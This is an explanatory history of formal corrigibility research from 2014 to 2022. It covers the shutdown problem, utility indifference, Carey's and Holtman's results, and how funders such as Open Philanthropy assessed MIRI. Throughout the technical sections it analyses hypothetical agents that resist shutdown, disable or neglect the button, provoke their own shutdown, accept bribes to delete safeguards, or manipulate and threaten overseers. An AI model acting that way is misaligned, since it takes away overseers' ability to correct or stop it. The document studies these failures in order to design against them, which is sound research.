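# Grantmaker priorities and the quiet years of formal corrigibility theory, 2018 to 2022

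## What formal corrigibility theory is and who paid for it

An AI agent is corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown by its overseers and does not try to prevent or manipulate it. Formal corrigibility theory consists of mathematical definitions, theorems and algorithms for such agents. It does not include essays about corrigibility or tests of trained models. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term to AI safety research, along with the puzzle that researchers in the field have worked on since.

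Researchers published a burst of formal work on corrigibility around 2015 and little between 2018 and 2022. The usual explanations for the gap involve money: grants from Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety in those years; a turn to undisclosed research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley; and the growth of better-funded work on language models. "Corrigibility" (2015) had four authors, three of whom worked at MIRI. Whether funders influenced the researchers or followed them depends largely on dates and stated reasons, but also on what the researchers were trying to prove and how far they had got.

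### The shutdown problem

The agents in this literature choose whichever action has the highest expected utility, where utility is a number that scores outcomes. Such an agent has a reason to resist correction, even if its goal is mistaken and nobody gave it a survival instinct. It rates any replacement goal by its current goal, which it would stop pursuing if its programmers made the change.

Soares and his co-authors, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, call an agent corrigible only if it meets at least four conditions. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It must tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds new agents, which must also be corrigible.

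They also explain why two obvious remedies fall short. One is to add a penalty for deception to the agent's utility function. An agent that still gains from misleading its programmers will then look for ways to do so that the definition of deception misses. The other is to make the agent uncertain about its goal so that it keeps learning. But uncertainty about what a rule requires gives the agent no reason to accept a change to the rule. An agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whatever that turns out to require, might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

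To get something small enough for mathematics, the authors reduce correction to its crudest form, a shutdown button. The agent acts once, observes whether someone has pressed the button, then acts again. The programmers have a utility function N for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and a utility function S that rewards shutting down. The shutdown problem is to combine them into one function that meets five requirements:

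1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise bring about a press.
4. It builds helpers and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises N.

### Utility indifference

The simplest combination scores the agent by N when nobody presses the button and by S when somebody does. The agent's behaviour then depends on how the two scores compare. Suppose it expects utility 10 without a press and 2 with one, and the chance of a press is 50%. Keeping the button gives an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Disabling it reduces utility by 1 but guarantees the better case, which gives 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent disables the button.

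Utility indifference adds a compensating term to the agent's payoff when the button is pressed. Adding 8 makes a press worth 2 + 8 = 10, the same as no press. Keeping the button is then worth 10 and disabling it is still worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone. Too large a term gives the agent a reason to cause a press. If the term is 18, a press is worth 20 and keeping the button is worth 15, so the agent does better by giving up 1 to guarantee a press, which is worth 19. Soares and colleagues prove in general that the agent will give up utility to prevent a press if the shutdown payoff is low enough, and to cause one if it is high enough.

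The idea came from Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. In *Utility indifference* (2010), he imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, guarding an AI. A clever AI that meant to defect would first seize the detonator or the person. If it valued its own destruction as highly as success, it would have no reason to do so, and the guard could still destroy it.

A fixed bonus of 8 would not last, because the agent's prospects change. If it won a lottery and came to expect 50 without a press, a press worth 10 would again be something to avoid. The 2015 construction therefore recalculates the bonus for each first action a:

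f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a]

The first term gives the agent the reward it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second subtracts the reward it expects from shutting down. In the example this gives 10 − 2 = 8. The first term must be based on the case in which nobody presses the button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which concerns agents that learn their reward from a human, includes a naive version that instead gives the agent whatever it would expect on reaching the state where the button is. That agent may still gain by avoiding the state.

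With the correct term, the value of any action is E[N | no press, a], which does not include the probability of a press. The agent therefore has no reason to give up anything to change that probability, and once it observes a press, it acts on S and shuts down.

The same cancellation is the method's main weakness, because it removes the agent's motive to resist without giving it a motive to keep the button working. If the button needs some upkeep and removing it would save 0.1, removal is worth 10.1 and keeping the button is worth 10, so the agent removes it. Armstrong (2015) accepted this point in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, noting that an indifferent AI has no motive to protect the button and may dismantle it for raw materials, so indifference needs "more active measures" alongside it.

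Giving shutdown failures a very low value under S does not help either. For example, an agent writing control software for heavy machinery might have the option of software that ignores the button and is 0.1 more convenient. If the machines keep running after someone presses the button, S gives −100 instead of 2. But the bonus then rises to 10.1 − (−100) = 110.1, so the pressed case is worth −100 + 110.1 = 10.1, and the agent chooses the convenient software. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the convenience and however large the loss under S.

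They call the second flaw managing the news. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so by the formula this plan is worth 10, and the agent builds the arm. An agent that cannot reach its own button might commit to doing damage after bad luck, so that its programmers press the button. Either plan breaks the requirement that the agent not bring about its own shutdown.

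*Corrigibility* (2015) suggested that a different treatment of counterfactuals might repair the coin-toss flaw. It offered less hope for the neglected button, because the compensation that causes the neglect is central to the method. It also identified a conflict between two of its requirements, since an agent that uses any resources to preserve its shutdown behaviour is no longer only maximising N, and nobody had stated how much it ought to use. Nobody had specified S either, because it is not obvious what a machine halfway through constructing a building should do when told to stop. The paper called the problem "wide-open". Two years later, *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) still described corrigibility, in which the agent actively helps the people correcting it, as something further research might achieve by going beyond indifference.

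### Corrigibility in MIRI's agenda

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a technical report, divided MIRI's research programme into three parts. The largest, highly reliable agent design, covered realistic world-models (how an agent should reason about a world that contains it), decision theory, logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to facts the agent could in principle deduce but has not), and Vingean reflection (how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself). Another part, value specification, dealt with how a machine could learn what people want.

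Corrigibility belonged to the remaining part, error tolerance, together with utility indifference and the problem of building an agent that has little impact on the world. Error tolerance took up about a page, against roughly five for highly reliable agent design, which the authors said offered the most questions they could work on at the time. They still treated error tolerance as important, using it as their example of a problem nobody could safely hand over to advanced AI, since an AI with reasons to deceive its programmers is a poor choice for designing an AI without such reasons.

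*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) collects the arguments for and against highly reliable agent design, a long-disputed research area, and does not list corrigibility among that area's topics. A funder could doubt that work on logical uncertainty would ever make an AI system safer and still think the shutdown problem worth solving. Whether a funder supported "agent foundations" as a whole is therefore weak evidence of what it thought about corrigibility.

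### The institutions and their money

MIRI released the paper on 18 October 2014, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2014), three months before the workshop that published it. MIRI therefore paid for it with money raised by then, most of it from individuals. For the year to February 2014, MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) lists $525,000 from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel, $100,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and $690,000 from other individual donations and corporate matching. MIRI received no grants that year apart from Google's programme for nonprofits.

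MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) reports $1,237,557 in contributions for 2014, about a fifth of it from the Thiel Foundation. MIRI hired Soares and Fallenstein as full-time researchers in April 2014, six months before the paper came out. Its director wrote that McCaleb's 2013 gift had let the research programme move faster than planned, but did not credit the gift with the choice of subject. Small donors also kept giving. Soares (2015), in *2015 MIRI summer fundraiser*, reported $631,957 from 263 people, MIRI's largest drive up to that point.

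Other funders and institutions recur in the history of the quiet years:

- The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, opened a $10 million programme of AI safety grants in 2015 with money from Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, as Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* records. The institute also recommended $250,000 for a project under Fallenstein at MIRI, and the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests* names better toy models of corrigible agents among its aims. Few grants state an interest in the subject so directly.
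- Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, draws mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose foundation is Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy made its first large grant to MIRI, $500,000, despite "strong reservations" about the research.
- The Future of Humanity Institute was Armstrong's employer. Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, chiefly with a donation from the entrepreneur James Martin, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*. From 2020 its faculty at Oxford froze its fundraising and hiring, as the Future of Humanity Institute itself relates, and it closed in April 2024. This was a limit on money and staff that no grantmaker had chosen.
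- The Center for Human-Compatible AI is Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley. It favours agents that are uncertain about human preferences and learn them from people. MIRI disputed that such agents would stay correctable, and Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) goes through that argument.
- OpenAI, DeepMind and, from 2021, Anthropic are companies that train large AI models and employ safety researchers, mostly to run experiments on those models.
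- The FTX Future Fund made grants from February to November 2022 with money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The AI Alignment Awards, a prize contest, offered money for work on corrigibility itself.

### Three explanations of the lull

The field was so small that one person changing subjects could look like a trend. MIRI had one full-time technical researcher at the start of 2014 and four by the following spring. People have offered three explanations for the lull, and they predict different orders of events.

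Perhaps formal corrigibility theory went quiet because money was short, or because funders steered it elsewhere. If so, work on corrigibility should stop when the grants do and continue wherever someone still funds it specifically. A shortage should show in an organisation's accounts. Steering may not, because MIRI's income could hold steady while a larger flow of money creates jobs in another kind of research and draws away people who might have joined. Salaries and job offers therefore matter as much as grants. The dates may not match exactly, since a paper can appear long after its funding ends.

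If the researchers lost confidence in the theory, their reports of poor progress should predate the change in funding. MIRI made one remark that fits this pattern in July 2016, when it said that its 2015 progress had been worse than expected on error tolerance and better than expected on logical uncertainty. But one slow year is much weaker evidence than a statement that the approach will not work, and the researchers may have moved toward logical uncertainty because it was going well. Even an early doubt could reflect funders' views, because researchers often know what a funder thinks well before a grant decision appears.

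Money may also have reduced the researchers' need to publish. In 2014 MIRI aimed most of its research effort at attracting new people to the field, and papers served that purpose. An organisation with secure income has less need to prove itself in public. If this explanation is right, output should fall as income rises. The fall should be largest at MIRI, which made its research nondisclosed by default in November 2018, and much smaller at universities, where careers depend on papers whatever the budget. But a publication count cannot show whether researchers stopped working on corrigibility or only stopped publishing on it. That requires other evidence, such as what staff later said they had worked on, or results released after the secrecy ended.

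## What was published on corrigibility between 2015 and 2022

How quiet these years were depends on what counts as a publication on corrigibility. The count below includes only papers with a definition, theorem or algorithm about an agent accepting shutdown or correction. This excludes research agendas such as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), whose entry on corrigibility restates earlier definitions and results. It also excludes test environments such as DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small simulated worlds, one of which has a stop button. Each paper appears once, under the year of its first public version.

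Everitt, Lea and Hutter, in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), sorted the formal work up to that point into three approaches:

- **Indifference** covers compensating terms of the kind that utility indifference uses. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong applied the idea to common learning algorithms, so that the algorithms do not learn to prevent interruptions.
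- **Ignorance** means building an agent that behaves as if shutdown were certain not to happen. Armstrong showed that this is equivalent to indifference in a certain sense.
- **Uncertainty** is the Berkeley approach, in which agents learn their reward from a human. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took this route in *The Off-Switch Game*, and so did Smitha Milli and colleagues in *Should Robots Be Obedient?*, which asks when a machine should follow a human's orders.

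Koen Holtman, a computing scientist and systems architect in Eindhoven, wrote every paper in the count from 2018 to 2021: *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) and *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021). For comparison, the table continues to 2025 with *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) and *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025).

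| Year | Paper | Institution | Source of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Soares and colleagues, *Corrigibility* (published 2015) | MIRI; Future of Humanity Institute | MIRI's donors; Armstrong's institute |
| 2015 | Armstrong, *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* | Future of Humanity Institute | The institute |
| 2016 | Orseau and Armstrong, *Safely Interruptible Agents* | DeepMind; Future of Humanity Institute | Both employers |
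| 2016 | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, *The Off-Switch Game* (published 2017) | University of California, Berkeley | Not known |
| 2017 | Milli and colleagues, *Should Robots Be Obedient?* | University of California, Berkeley | Not known |
| 2017 | Carey, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* | None given | MIRI |
| 2017 | Armstrong and O'Rourke, *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* | Future of Humanity Institute (Armstrong) | Not known |
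| 2018 | None identified | | |
| 2019 | Holtman, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* | None | Self-funded |
| 2020 | Holtman, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* | None | Self-funded |
| 2021 | Holtman, *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* | None | Self-funded |
| 2022 | None identified | | |
| 2023 | Carey and Everitt, *Human Control* | University of Oxford; DeepMind | Not known |
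| 2024 | Thornley, *The Shutdown Problem* | University of Oxford | Not known |
| 2025 | Hudson, *Corrigibility Transformation* | University of Toronto | Not known |

Seven papers appeared from 2014 to 2017 and three from 2018 to 2021, so the later period was quiet by this rule. The busiest year was 2017, later than the burst around 2015 that is usually described. Armstrong was an author of four of the seven early papers, so a change in his interests alone could explain much of the fall. MIRI paid for all or part of two. It announced its nondisclosure policy in November 2018, so secrecy explains the gap in 2018 only if MIRI had begun holding results back earlier.

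The figures are more reliable for the early years because in 2019 Holtman searched for every mathematical paper on corrigibility and did not repeat the search. The later figures are therefore minimums, and the blank for 2022 is only weak evidence that nobody published that year.

### A wider count

The fall disappears if the count takes in neighbouring subjects:

- Impact measures penalise an agent for changing its surroundings more than its task requires. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed one in 2018, and Alex Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed another soon after.
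- Power-seeking theorems concern what most goals have in common. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments most reward functions favour keeping options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown.
- Agent-incentive analysis uses causal diagrams to work out what an agent stands to gain by influencing. Tom Everitt published two papers of this kind with different co-authors in 2019, and a third, *Agent Incentives* (2021), with Ryan Carey and others.

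These six papers raise the total for 2018 to 2021 to at least nine. Counting this broadly also adds at least one earlier paper, a 2016 study by Everitt and colleagues of when agents keep their goals, which brings the total for 2014 to 2017 to eight. But most of this work explains why an agent would resist correction, or limits the damage it does, without designing an agent that accepts correction. The wider count is therefore better evidence of continued work near the shutdown problem than of attempts to solve it.

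In 2019, Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield at Berkeley compared an AI's goals with contracts that cannot provide for every case. At DeepMind, Everitt and his colleagues developed the theory of incentives, and Carey, whose 2017 paper MIRI had supported, joined them as a co-author. Turner, a doctoral student, received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a small grantmaker, for a thesis that was to cover corrigibility.

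### Carey's counterexample

Carey's paper responds to a Berkeley result about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a human and a machine pursue the same reward but only the human knows exactly what it is. An order to shut down gives the machine information about the reward, and therefore a reason to obey. The Berkeley researchers proved that disobeying orders does no harm on average if the machine's beliefs about the reward are correct. Carey asked what happens when the programmers have made a mistake.

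In Carey's game the machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases the programmers have made a sign error, and the machine uses 2 + 52θ instead, which gives 2 or 54.

A machine with the faulty formula always takes the risky action, because even the lowest value it considers possible, 2, is more than 1. When θ is 1, which happens 5% of the time, the human loses 50, an average loss of 2.5. The most the human can gain in any other case is 2, so the other 95% of cases add at most 1.9 to the average, and the human loses on average whatever orders they give.

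A shutdown button partway along the risky path does not help. The order to stop is evidence about θ, but the mistake is in the formula, and under that formula no value of θ makes stopping worthwhile. If the programmers instead hard-code obedience to the button, the human can ask for the safe action and press the button if the machine takes the risky one. This gives 1 when the machine works and 0 when it does not, an average of 0.9.

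Hard-coding also fails if the machine can take a path around the button. The faulty machine expects the human to press only by accident, and it takes the detour to avoid even that small chance. Giving the machine a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly, so the game is worth nothing. Carey also considered keeping the machine exactly indifferent and letting the human break ties. The machine would then be indifferent whenever a button was available, so the human would have to make every such decision and the machine's autonomy would serve no purpose.

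Milli and colleagues had proposed a safeguard against this kind of error. The machine follows orders for a trial period, checks how well its model predicted them, and defers permanently if the model did badly. Carey replied with an example of a machine that cannot tell two actions apart. Because it treats them as one action, it scores its predictions of the human's behavior as perfect, and then always carries out the worse of the two. If the better action is shutting down, the machine ignores every instruction to shut down.

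Carey chose the numbers to make the failure visible, so the example doesn't show how common such failures would be. It does show that the Berkeley guarantee depends on the programmers having made no serious mistake, the case in which a shutdown button matters least. Carey wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that could override the rest of the machine. He also wanted the machine to have no reason to remove the module and some small reason to keep it. He thought it "quite feasible" to describe such a system within CIRL. MIRI paid for Carey's research, so it was still funding work on corrigibility in 2017, and he did not regard the problem as hopeless.

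### Holtman's safety layer

Holtman returned to utility indifference with the example of a car factory run by an agent that can predict its world perfectly. The agent can build ten cars in each time step. A petrol car earns a reward of 2 until the public presses a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. If the agent does nothing to influence them, people press the button at the end of the sixth step. The agent can build nine cars and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

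In simulation, an ordinary reward-maximising agent lobbied for delay whenever it had any lobbying power. Raising the reward for electric cars to exactly 2 after the press stopped the lobbying, but at 2.5 the agent lobbied for an earlier press. Holtman's safety layer finds the balance automatically. It adds a correction like the compensating term of 2015, which the agent calculates when someone presses the button:

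f = V(N) − V(S)

V(N) and V(S) are the future rewards from the agent's normal goal N and from S, its goal after the button press. With this term, the lobbying disappeared at every strength Holtman tested.

In their 2015 design, Soares and colleagues treated the reward function as something outside the world that nothing could alter. Holtman's main change was to place it inside the world, where the agent could rewrite it or an accident could damage it. This gives the agent a reason to protect its own shutdown behaviour. Suppose that when the button is pressed, V(N) is 80 and V(S) is 50. The correction is 30, which brings the total to 80. If the agent had earlier tampered with S, its successor might earn only 40 by the original standard. The original agent still calculates the correction as 30, so it values that future at 70. If there is any chance of a press, it does better to leave S alone.

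Holtman proved that before the press the agent acts exactly like one that pursues N (with one addition, described below), and that afterwards it acts exactly like one that pursues S. The proof needs three assumptions:

1. The agent can always find a best action that leaves its reward function intact.
2. The rewards do not depend on which reward function is inside the agent.
3. The physics of the world does not depend on it either.

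While trying to drop the third assumption, Holtman found that an agent could build a device that detects the switch to S and then sabotages electric-car production. The sabotage lowers V(S), and because the correction term subtracts V(S), the agent receives a larger correction. He designed a more complex correction term to remove that incentive.

Holtman's simulations also showed how the first assumption can fail. When a visitor offered the agent a bribe of petrol cars to delete its correction term, the agent refused four cars but accepted six. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the bribe had to reach about 5,000 cars. But Holtman noted that so large a penalty would lead an agent to devote a lot of resources to guarding against remote dangers, and would make it easy to extort.

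The addition to N addresses the neglect that indifference causes. In one simulation, the corrected agent would not give up a single car to save the equipment it would need for electric production after a button press. Holtman added a penalty that applies whenever an agent pursuing S could not achieve a minimum score. He also proposed adding a sixth requirement to the five from 2015, that the agent maintain whatever it needs to shut down properly.

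The proofs do not cover all of those requirements. If disabling the button raised output by 1%, the simulated agent would disable it or press it, depending on which option it had. Holtman proposed engineering the system to make interference harder, for example by having the agent treat the absence of regular encrypted permission messages as a press. He also relied on the expectation that advanced agents would prefer helpers they can stop. In his own example, a helper that builds only petrol engines escapes the penalty because the reward function counts finished cars. Holtman concluded that he had closed "the major open points" of the 2015 paper. That is fair for the agent's motive to preserve its shutdown behaviour, but the results for the neglected button and for helpers depend on good design and on assumptions about what agents will tend to do.

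### Counterfactual planning

In 2020 Holtman replaced the button with an input terminal through which people can keep revising the agent's goals, and reported that this design partly, and sometimes fully, suppresses the agent's incentive to manipulate those people. The 2021 paper achieved the same behaviour with simpler mathematics. Holtman separated the learning world, where the agent acts and gathers data, from the planning world, a model it uses to decide what to do. In counterfactual planning, the designer deliberately makes this model inaccurate, whereas in ordinary planning it is as accurate as possible.

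For a stop button, the designer leaves the button's effect out of the planning world. The agent may predict that someone will press the button, but a press changes nothing in that world, so the agent gains nothing directly by preventing one. In the real world, a press still stops the agent. Holtman also added two automatic stops, one after a fixed time and one when the agent's expected score rises so high that it may be becoming too powerful to oversee.

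The terminal works in a similar way. Suppose an agent can make 10 paperclips or type in a new reward function that gives 10^10000 reward whatever it does. An ordinary planner types in the new function because its model predicts an enormous future reward. Holtman's planner scores every future step by the current function, so tampering adds nothing to its score and it makes the paperclips. Holtman accordingly defined an agent as indifferent to a part of its planning world if setting that part to any value leaves the agent's expected score unchanged.

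Holtman's construction removes only the direct incentive. An agent might still work out that threatening people is the fastest way to get paperclips, and that threats work better once it has blocked the button. It might also melt the terminal down for scrap metal, so Holtman suggested placing the terminal far from the factory and supplying cheaper metal nearby. The design assumes that the agent's learned model is approximately right, and random exploration could still damage the safeguards. Holtman considered it an unsolved problem to stop every helper the agent might build, and he wrote that no technique could provably reduce the remaining risks to zero.

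### What the word came to mean

Robert Miles suggested the word "corrigibility" to Yudkowsky in 2014 as a name for an idea already under discussion at MIRI. People soon used it for different things. When *Double corrigibility* applied it to utility indifference, someone at MIRI who had helped introduce the term objected that it named the "broad vague problem" and that indifference was only one attempt to solve it.

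In 2021 Holtman surveyed the meanings of "corrigibility". The 2015 paper had left its list of requirements open, and later writers had added many more. Some used the word for an agent that does not resist shutdown, others for one that does not resist changes to its goals. In 2017 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, used it for an agent that actively helps people understand and improve what they are asking for. Holtman pointed out that such an agent might ask excellent questions about its users' goals and still refuse any change to its own. For agents that learn from a reward signal, he suggested that the useful meaning was whether people stay in control of the goal visible in the agent's actions. Turner had proposed a single definition in 2020, that the AI lets people correct it and does not manipulate them. Holtman liked this definition but had given up on restoring a shared meaning,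 and he avoided the word in his later papers where he could. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* also begins by noting how many ways people use the word, then takes a definition from a work of fiction by Yudkowsky.

Holtman said this drift hurt the reception of his 2019 paper. He had assumed that safety researchers would read "corrigibility" as the 2015 list of mathematical requirements, and learned late in 2019 that they did not. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that he had not seen the paper and would be very surprised if it delivered what its abstract promised. Turner, after reading about six pages, agreed that the abstract claimed too much. He thought it promised safety for arbitrarily advanced agents, when Holtman had proved a formal property that might correspond to safe behaviour in some situations. Holtman replied that he had meant only the formal requirements, in worlds that satisfied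 his assumptions, and that his critics wanted perfect guarantees that nobody could give.

Some of the disagreement was substantive. Turner argued that nobody knows how to make an advanced agent's model pick out the right event, such as a person pressing the button rather than a rock falling on it. Holtman answered that any press should stop the agent, whatever caused it, because he trusted a simple signal more than a learned judgement about who had pressed. This resolves the rock example but leaves open whether the agent's model represents the signal correctly. Holtman had said in the paper that he was assuming reliable sensors. Turner also thought indifference was necessary but not sufficient for corrigibility, and a clearer abstract would not have answered that objection.

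Other researchers engaged more closely with Holtman's work. In the 2021 paper, Holtman thanks Armstrong, Carey and Jonathan Uesato for comments on drafts, and Everitt for many discussions of the mathematics. Years later, some forum users called the 2019 work "Holtman's neglected result". One admirer thought it formalised the shutdown problem better than the 2015 paper had. A critic thought it worse, because its many time steps complicated the proofs without adding anything that helped an agent accept shutdown. Holtman conceded that the dense mathematics partly explained the neglect, but complained that people took MIRI's word that the problem was unsolved without reading MIRI's papers.

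Holtman's forum profile describes his work as "self-funded AI/AGI safety research". The description is undated, but his papers list a city instead of an institution, and the 2021 acknowledgements name no funder. He later received a grant. His case shows that someone with the necessary training could produce theorems about shutdown without a grant, an employer in the field or MIRI's backing, but it does not show how many others would have done so with funding.

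## Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI, 2016 to 2020

While Holtman was paying for his own research, MIRI was receiving the largest grants in its history, about $14.6 million in general support from Open Philanthropy between 2016 and 2020. The first grant was the smallest, and Open Philanthropy published a long explanation of why it did not give more. If a funder's doubts discouraged work on corrigibility, that explanation should include them.

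### The work under review

Outsiders found MIRI hard to assess. Its researchers worked outside universities on problems that fitted no established subfield, and Open Philanthropy knew of few people with the right background to judge the results. In 2016 it asked MIRI for papers or results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. It asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, because it wanted to know what one more hire might contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, who was one of its own advisers. The review covered five items:

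1. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, on how a logical system can reason about its own proofs.
2. *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy on what counts as a good approximation.
3. *Inductive Coherence*, by Scott Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Abram Demski and Nate Soares, on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements.
4. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, on learning from answers that arrive late.
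5. An unpublished result on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to conjectures before anyone has proved or disproved them.

All five belonged to highly reliable agent design. The first concerned reflective reasoning and the other four logical uncertainty. None was about corrigibility.

The first paper considers a program that may replace itself with a new version after checking that the new version is sound. By Gödel's theorems, a strong logical system cannot prove its own consistency, so a program cannot fully verify a successor that reasons in the same logic. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore built a tower of systems in which each level assumes the existence of one more very large set than the level below. Any formula the system can prove using n such sets is true if n + 1 of them exist. A program that starts with n levels can then approve a successor with n − 1, which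 can approve one with n − 2. An adviser quoted in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) gave the example of an operating system that can rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file. The shutdown problem also requires a safeguard that lasts through self-modification, but the paper does not address an agent that has a reason to remove it.

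The third and fourth papers concern how to estimate the probability of a mathematical claim before computing the answer. For example, the digit of π in position 10^100 either is 7 or is not, so ordinary probability theory gives the claim a probability of 1 or 0, although a sensible guess would be 1/10. *Inductive Coherence* describes a program whose estimates improve the longer it runs and respect logical relations between claims. If it knows that two claims exclude each other, it gives them probabilities that add up to at most 1. In the paper on delays, a program learns from patterns in past answers. If answer n takes about e^n steps to arrive, the program has only about log T answers after T steps, too few to tell which forecasting method to trust. The proof therefore assumes that one of the available methods is already the best possible, and shows that the program's predictions eventually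 become as good as that method's.

MIRI valued these two papers mainly as a pair. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) explained that the simplest way to respect logical relations and the simplest way to learn from patterns did not fit together. Logical induction came out of attempts to combine them.

Corrigibility was absent partly because the review's 18-month limit ruled out the paper that MIRI had released in October 2014. But Soares later said that the first four results MIRI sent were the ones it considered its most important from 2015, and none of those was about corrigibility. The nearest candidate was Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which MIRI listed among its fellows' and associates' publications for 2016, though it may have come too late for the review.

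Fallenstein and Soares, two of the three MIRI researchers who co-wrote *Corrigibility* (2015), also co-wrote three of the four papers in the review. Those three papers were public by April 2016, five months before MIRI announced its first Open Philanthropy grant, so both researchers were already publishing on other problems before the money arrived.

### The reviewers' findings

Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the four papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers. MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep the logical induction result confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, heard a presentation of it and wrote reviews. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought its agenda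 would make advanced AI safer. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

They concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on its agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might support. They called the second conclusion "particularly tentative", and some advisers thought versions of the research could be valuable if someone pursued them effectively. The advisers agreed most strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) within 20 years.

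Reviewers generally found the papers nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output with what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They thought a supervised student would have produced substantially more.

The individual reviews varied. The outside reviewer of the first paper estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project. One adviser considered the paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research because they expected advanced AI to reason mostly by rules of thumb and only occasionally by proof. Another adviser rated it about as promising as other safety proposals.

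The paper on delayed answers got worse reviews. One outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two. The other estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks to derive them, plus a month or two to write out a correct argument, and found gaps in the published proof. Soares conceded that the proof was lax, and Taylor posted clarifications.

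An adviser objected that the definition in *Inductive Coherence* describes how a program's estimates behave given unlimited time. A program could satisfy it and still assign certainty to something it had not proved, as long as it corrected the estimate after more computation. The adviser preferred research like double Q-learning, which corrects a popular learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how good its situation is. An outside reviewer complained about the running time, which grows doubly exponentially. Soares answered that the existing ideals of reasoning cannot be computed at all, so an algorithm that finishes is progress.

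Before the reviews, Soares warned Open Philanthropy that he put the chance of a lukewarm outside response to *Inductive Coherence* at 60%, and the chance of a good response to the paper on delays at 8%. He agreed afterwards that neither paper was compelling alone, but he was surprised by how much weight Open Philanthropy gave the reviews, and he thought the reviewers had judged the difficulty of the wrong step. The main proof on delays took less than a week. In his view, the hard part was Garrabrant's realisation that a good reasoner needs two abilities that the obvious methods cannot provide together, and the difficulty of such a step is easy to miss once somebody has taken it. The later praise for logical induction gives this argument some support, but it does not help settle whether the work was relevant to AI safety.

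Soares attributed most of the disagreement about relevance to two beliefs. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about making advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

Some of the trouble came from the conversation itself. Dewey asked which specific failure MIRI expected in an advanced AI if its programmers did not understand logical uncertainty. Soares tried to answer, and later decided he should have said at once that MIRI mostly did not choose its problems that way. Dewey's question would have been much easier to answer for corrigibility, because the failure is simple to state: the agent disables its shutdown button.

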